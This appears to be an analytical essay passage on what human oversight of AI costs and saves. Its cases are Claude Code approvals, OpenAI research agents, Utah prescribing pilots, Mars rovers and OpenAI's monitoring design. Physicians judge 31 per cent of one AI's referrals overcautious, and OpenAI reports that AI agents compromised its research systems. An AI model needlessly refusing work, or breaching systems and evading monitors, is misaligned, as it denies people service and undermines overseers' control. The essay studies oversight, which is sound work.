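The most important result for oversight is that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people, but better than the people alone when the people outperformed the AI. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn of possible publication bias and differences in study design. Still, the result suggests that a human reviewer could become a handicap as machines improve.

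Suppose a machine decides correctly 95 per cent of the time and its reviewer catches half of its mistakes. She improves accuracy only if she wrongly overrules fewer than 2.6 per cent of its correct decisions. If the machine improves to 99 per cent, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, though. If the machine's rare mistakes are catastrophic and hers only cause delay, her review can be worthwhile even when it lowers the number of correct decisions.

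Two later medical trials show that results depend heavily on the person's job. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in invented medical cases and where to seek care. Given the cases directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots identified one less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than a control group without them. The participants were members of the public describing symptoms, not trained reviewers, so the trial mostly measured how much information is lost between a person and a machine.

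In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on a trial with nearly 106,000 women, in which an AI system sorted the scans of half the women by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the others, with the AI's markings to help them. This group needed 44 per cent fewer readings than the other, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in it, compared with 5.0. Follow-up results in 2026 covered cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which an earlier scan might have shown. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial shows that people can do much less checking without missing more cancers, but a radiologist still looked at every scan, so it didn't test screening without any human check.

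### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the figure rises to over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session.

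Experienced users also interrupt more often. People with around 10 sessions stop the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two user messages), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced people. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Having the user watch and interrupt, instead of approving each action, reduces the time the agent spends waiting more than it reduces the user's labour. If an agent takes 40 actions and each approval takes 15 seconds, the agent waits ten minutes in total. If the user only watches and interrupts once for two minutes, the wait falls by four fifths. But she still spends her time watching, unless she does something else, in which case she is supervising less.

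People also seem to be less involved in harder work. When agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 per cent of their actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The drop fits the Singapore Consensus's view that nobody can approve every step of a long task. It also means that people look less closely at the tasks where mistakes may be hardest to find.

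The agent makes up for some of the missing supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asks for approval or confirmation. The machine therefore partly sets its own referral share, which is efficient if it can tell when a task is beyond its ability. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A machine trying to avoid supervision would ask fewer questions.

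Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models, better software and growing trust could all have contributed. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data support the claim about friction better than the claim about safety, because they show how people supervise but not how many mistakes they miss.

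### What people still do in an AI laboratory

Delays caused by human involvement could compound in AI research, because faster research leads to better machines, which speed up research again. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

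The rates vary widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with two more of its figures, reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article.

| Task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
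| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

At OpenAI, the highest figure for agents is for monitoring training runs, which is itself a kind of supervision, and people are still correcting code. If people simply moved from acts to goals as machines improved, agents would instead do best at routine engineering and worst at supervision. According to an earlier OpenAI report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), people also set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up only a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

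The figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. The success rate would rise without any change in the agents if researchers began to delegate easier tasks of the same length, and it would understate the agents' improvement if they began to delegate harder ones.

Even a task that an agent completes unaided may take up someone's time. According to the September report, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions apparently finished assignments with mistakes that take substantial work to correct. Unless an automatic test can identify the 46 per cent of tasks that succeeded, a person has to check every task, including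 those that turn out to need no intervention.

The amount of machine work to review is growing. By October, agents were doing an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher each day, or about 46 hours, according to iXBT. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it.

The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes an example that depended on automatic tests. Karpathy, an AI researcher, had spent months adjusting the training of a small language model by hand. He then let an agent work on it for one night, and it found improvements he had overlooked. He advises researchers to take themselves out of the process wherever an objective measure exists, but he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

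*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment that supports his caution. The researchers gave leading agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing and six days to work. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them because of poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and ended with more than half the budget for AI models unspent.

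A supervisor who checked in at the end of the first day might have saved the other five days. Human judgement would probably have made this work more efficient, even if the machines had waited several hours for it. However, there were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

### A falling referral share in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI app from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the app sends it. For the next 400, a physician reviews each prescription afterwards. From then on, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month.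 *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, from the local radio station KDXU, instead describes the last stage as a weekly sample.

From the 101st patient, doctors review prescriptions only after they are issued, unless the app isn't confident enough to choose a treatment and refers the patient to a doctor. If the trial reaches 10,000 patients with one prescription each, and doctors check exactly a tenth of prescriptions in the last stage, they will have approved 1 per cent in advance and reviewed another 13.5 per cent afterwards. Later review can't stop a bad prescription from going out, but it can prevent the same mistake from being repeated with later patients.

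Nolla's trial makes this arrangement relatively safe by limiting what the app can do. The app chooses among eight creams and gels, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the trial excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. The company must report any harm to the state within 24 hours. Because the app can act alone within these limits, oversight adds little delay, but the app can't prescribe the pills that some patients need.

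Reviewing 100 patients is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 clean cases, the limit is 0.6 per cent. To rule out a serious harm that affects one patient in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean cases. The schedule therefore suits decisions about skin creams much better than it would suit decisions where a single mistake could be disastrous.

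An older pilot in the same state provides better evidence of what reviewers catch. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on the first five months, when physicians reviewed every recommendation. The AI proposed a renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. The reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9 per cent. They judged 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious.

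In a thousand requests, that means the AI would propose 720 renewals, about 65 of which the reviewer would have held back, and refer 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. If physicians stopped approving renewals in advance, the share of requests referred to them would fall from 100 to 28 per cent, and those 65 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. Some of those patients would have been fine. But physicians can also miss things, so their agreement doesn't prove that the AI was right.

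The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents recorded in the pilot ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", so the stakes of each review seem fairly low. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, patients pay $4 for a renewal, which would buy very little of a doctor's time. The agreement therefore lets the AI renew prescriptions on its own in a class of drugs once physicians have reviewed 250 renewals in that class. After that, physicians review a sample of about 10 per cent.

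The state's medical licensing board wanted Doctronic's pilot suspended, arguing that a renewal calls for a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such staged pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That description is accurate, and episodic review is also the source of the savings. Whether the objection is fair depends on how quickly sampling would detect a decline in the AI's performance. If the AI began making a new mistake in one renewal in a hundred, a 10 per cent sample would contain the mistake about once in every thousand renewals.

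### Supervising a rover on another planet

NASA engineers have supervised rovers on Mars since 1997. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can drive a rover in real time. When Mars is farthest away, the rover Perseverance, at its top speed of about 4 centimetres a second, would travel more than 100 metres before a driver on Earth could see a hazard and send it an order to stop.

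Light delay is only part of the wait, because controllers usually send one set of commands for each Martian day and then wait for satellites orbiting Mars to relay the results. They choose the destination and the rocks to drill, and decide what to do after a serious fault. The rover finds its own way around obstacles and stops if it can't find a safe path. It can also choose some rocks for its laser to analyse without waiting for scientists to look at the pictures.

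Verma and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that the rover's self-driving system assessed the route for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year (687 Earth days). An earlier rover, Opportunity, assessed its own route for only 2.4 kilometres in 14 years. Perseverance's longest one-day drive in the paper was 347.7 metres, a record it has since broken. If people could plan only 50 metres at a time from photographs and sent one plan a day, the same drive would take a week.

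People lost very little control in exchange. They still chose the destination but no longer chose the route around each rock, which had mattered to them only as a way of getting there. This is good evidence that having people decide on plans instead of individual actions can remove most of a delay.

About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands to its rovers for around two weeks. Controllers park the rovers and leave them simple jobs, such as recording the weather, instead of letting them explore alone. NASA can accept the lost time because nobody is competing to reach the same sites first. A civilisation that responded to lost contact in the same way would leave its distant probes idle nearly all the time.

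### What supervision uses up and what it saves

The gross efficiency penalty of oversight is everything it uses up, including the time that machines spend waiting. The net penalty is the gross penalty minus the losses that oversight prevents, and it can be negative. Most records cover only the gross penalty, because companies can count computers and hours more easily than the disasters that oversight prevented.

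In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published afterwards, gives an unusually direct figure for the overhead of the company's new monitoring, roughly 20 per cent of the computation being monitored. Simple detectors check everything a model writes and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more computation. A few cases reach people, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

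This design has little decision latency, since a machine keeps working until someone stops it. But the overhead is large, with 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of work, or a sixth of all the computation. If a civilisation lost a sixth of its size once, it would be 83 per cent as large as its rival. If it instead grew a sixth more slowly, it would be less than 1 per cent as large by the time the rival had grown by a factor of 10^13. OpenAI's figure isn't enough to tell which would happen. It applies to one system in its first weeks, and the company says the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work.

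Whether the monitoring reduces efficiency overall depends on what it prevents. If the extra computation it uses each year could otherwise do a fifth of a year's work, it breaks even by preventing one accident every five years that would have destroyed a full year's work. If it catches only half of such accidents, it breaks even when one threatens every two and a half years. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how often such accidents threaten or what share of them the monitoring catches.

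In August, OpenAI separately limited work on its model Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved other models onto the idle processors, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so the gross figure greatly overstates the net loss of computing power.

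It was probably larger when measured in useful research, because the company had presumably given the processors to Astra for good reason. OpenAI also says that its stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays included a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. A company can use the computing power freed by a pause for other projects, but the paused model is still delayed.

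Few of the other records measure prevented losses much better. In Anthropic's study, people interrupted the agent to supply missing context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Nobody checked what would have happened without the interruptions. Doctronic reported how often physicians disagreed with the AI, which is closer to counting errors, but not what happened to the patients. The Swedish screening trial comes closest to measuring prevented losses, because it compared two levels of human review in similar groups and then waited to see which cancers had been missed.

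### Short records of work that people can check

The longest of the AI-agent records covers less than a year. That is long enough to show users relaxing their approval of each action, but not whether they stop paying attention after many years without an accident, as Hendrycks expects. It also could not show the slow selection among machines in Lo and Zhao's model, which can take many human generations.

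These supervisors also work inside institutions that would stop a failing project. Utah took two drugs off Doctronic's list after the licensing board protested, and OpenAI's managers could halt a training run. Neither had to worry about a rival taking its territory in the meantime. OpenAI has competitors, but it can make up for a two-week pause with a good product.

Most importantly, people in these cases could still tell whether the work was good. Programmers can run the code, dermatologists can look at the skin, and NASA gets a photograph of where its rover stopped. When results couldn't be checked automatically, as in the six-day research experiment, the reviewers were experts who had already spent months on the same questions. A civilisation that sets only final goals would have to judge machines whose plans no person could follow, over periods longer than a human life. No existing trial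 has tested how much this would reduce efficiency or how often the overseers would be right.
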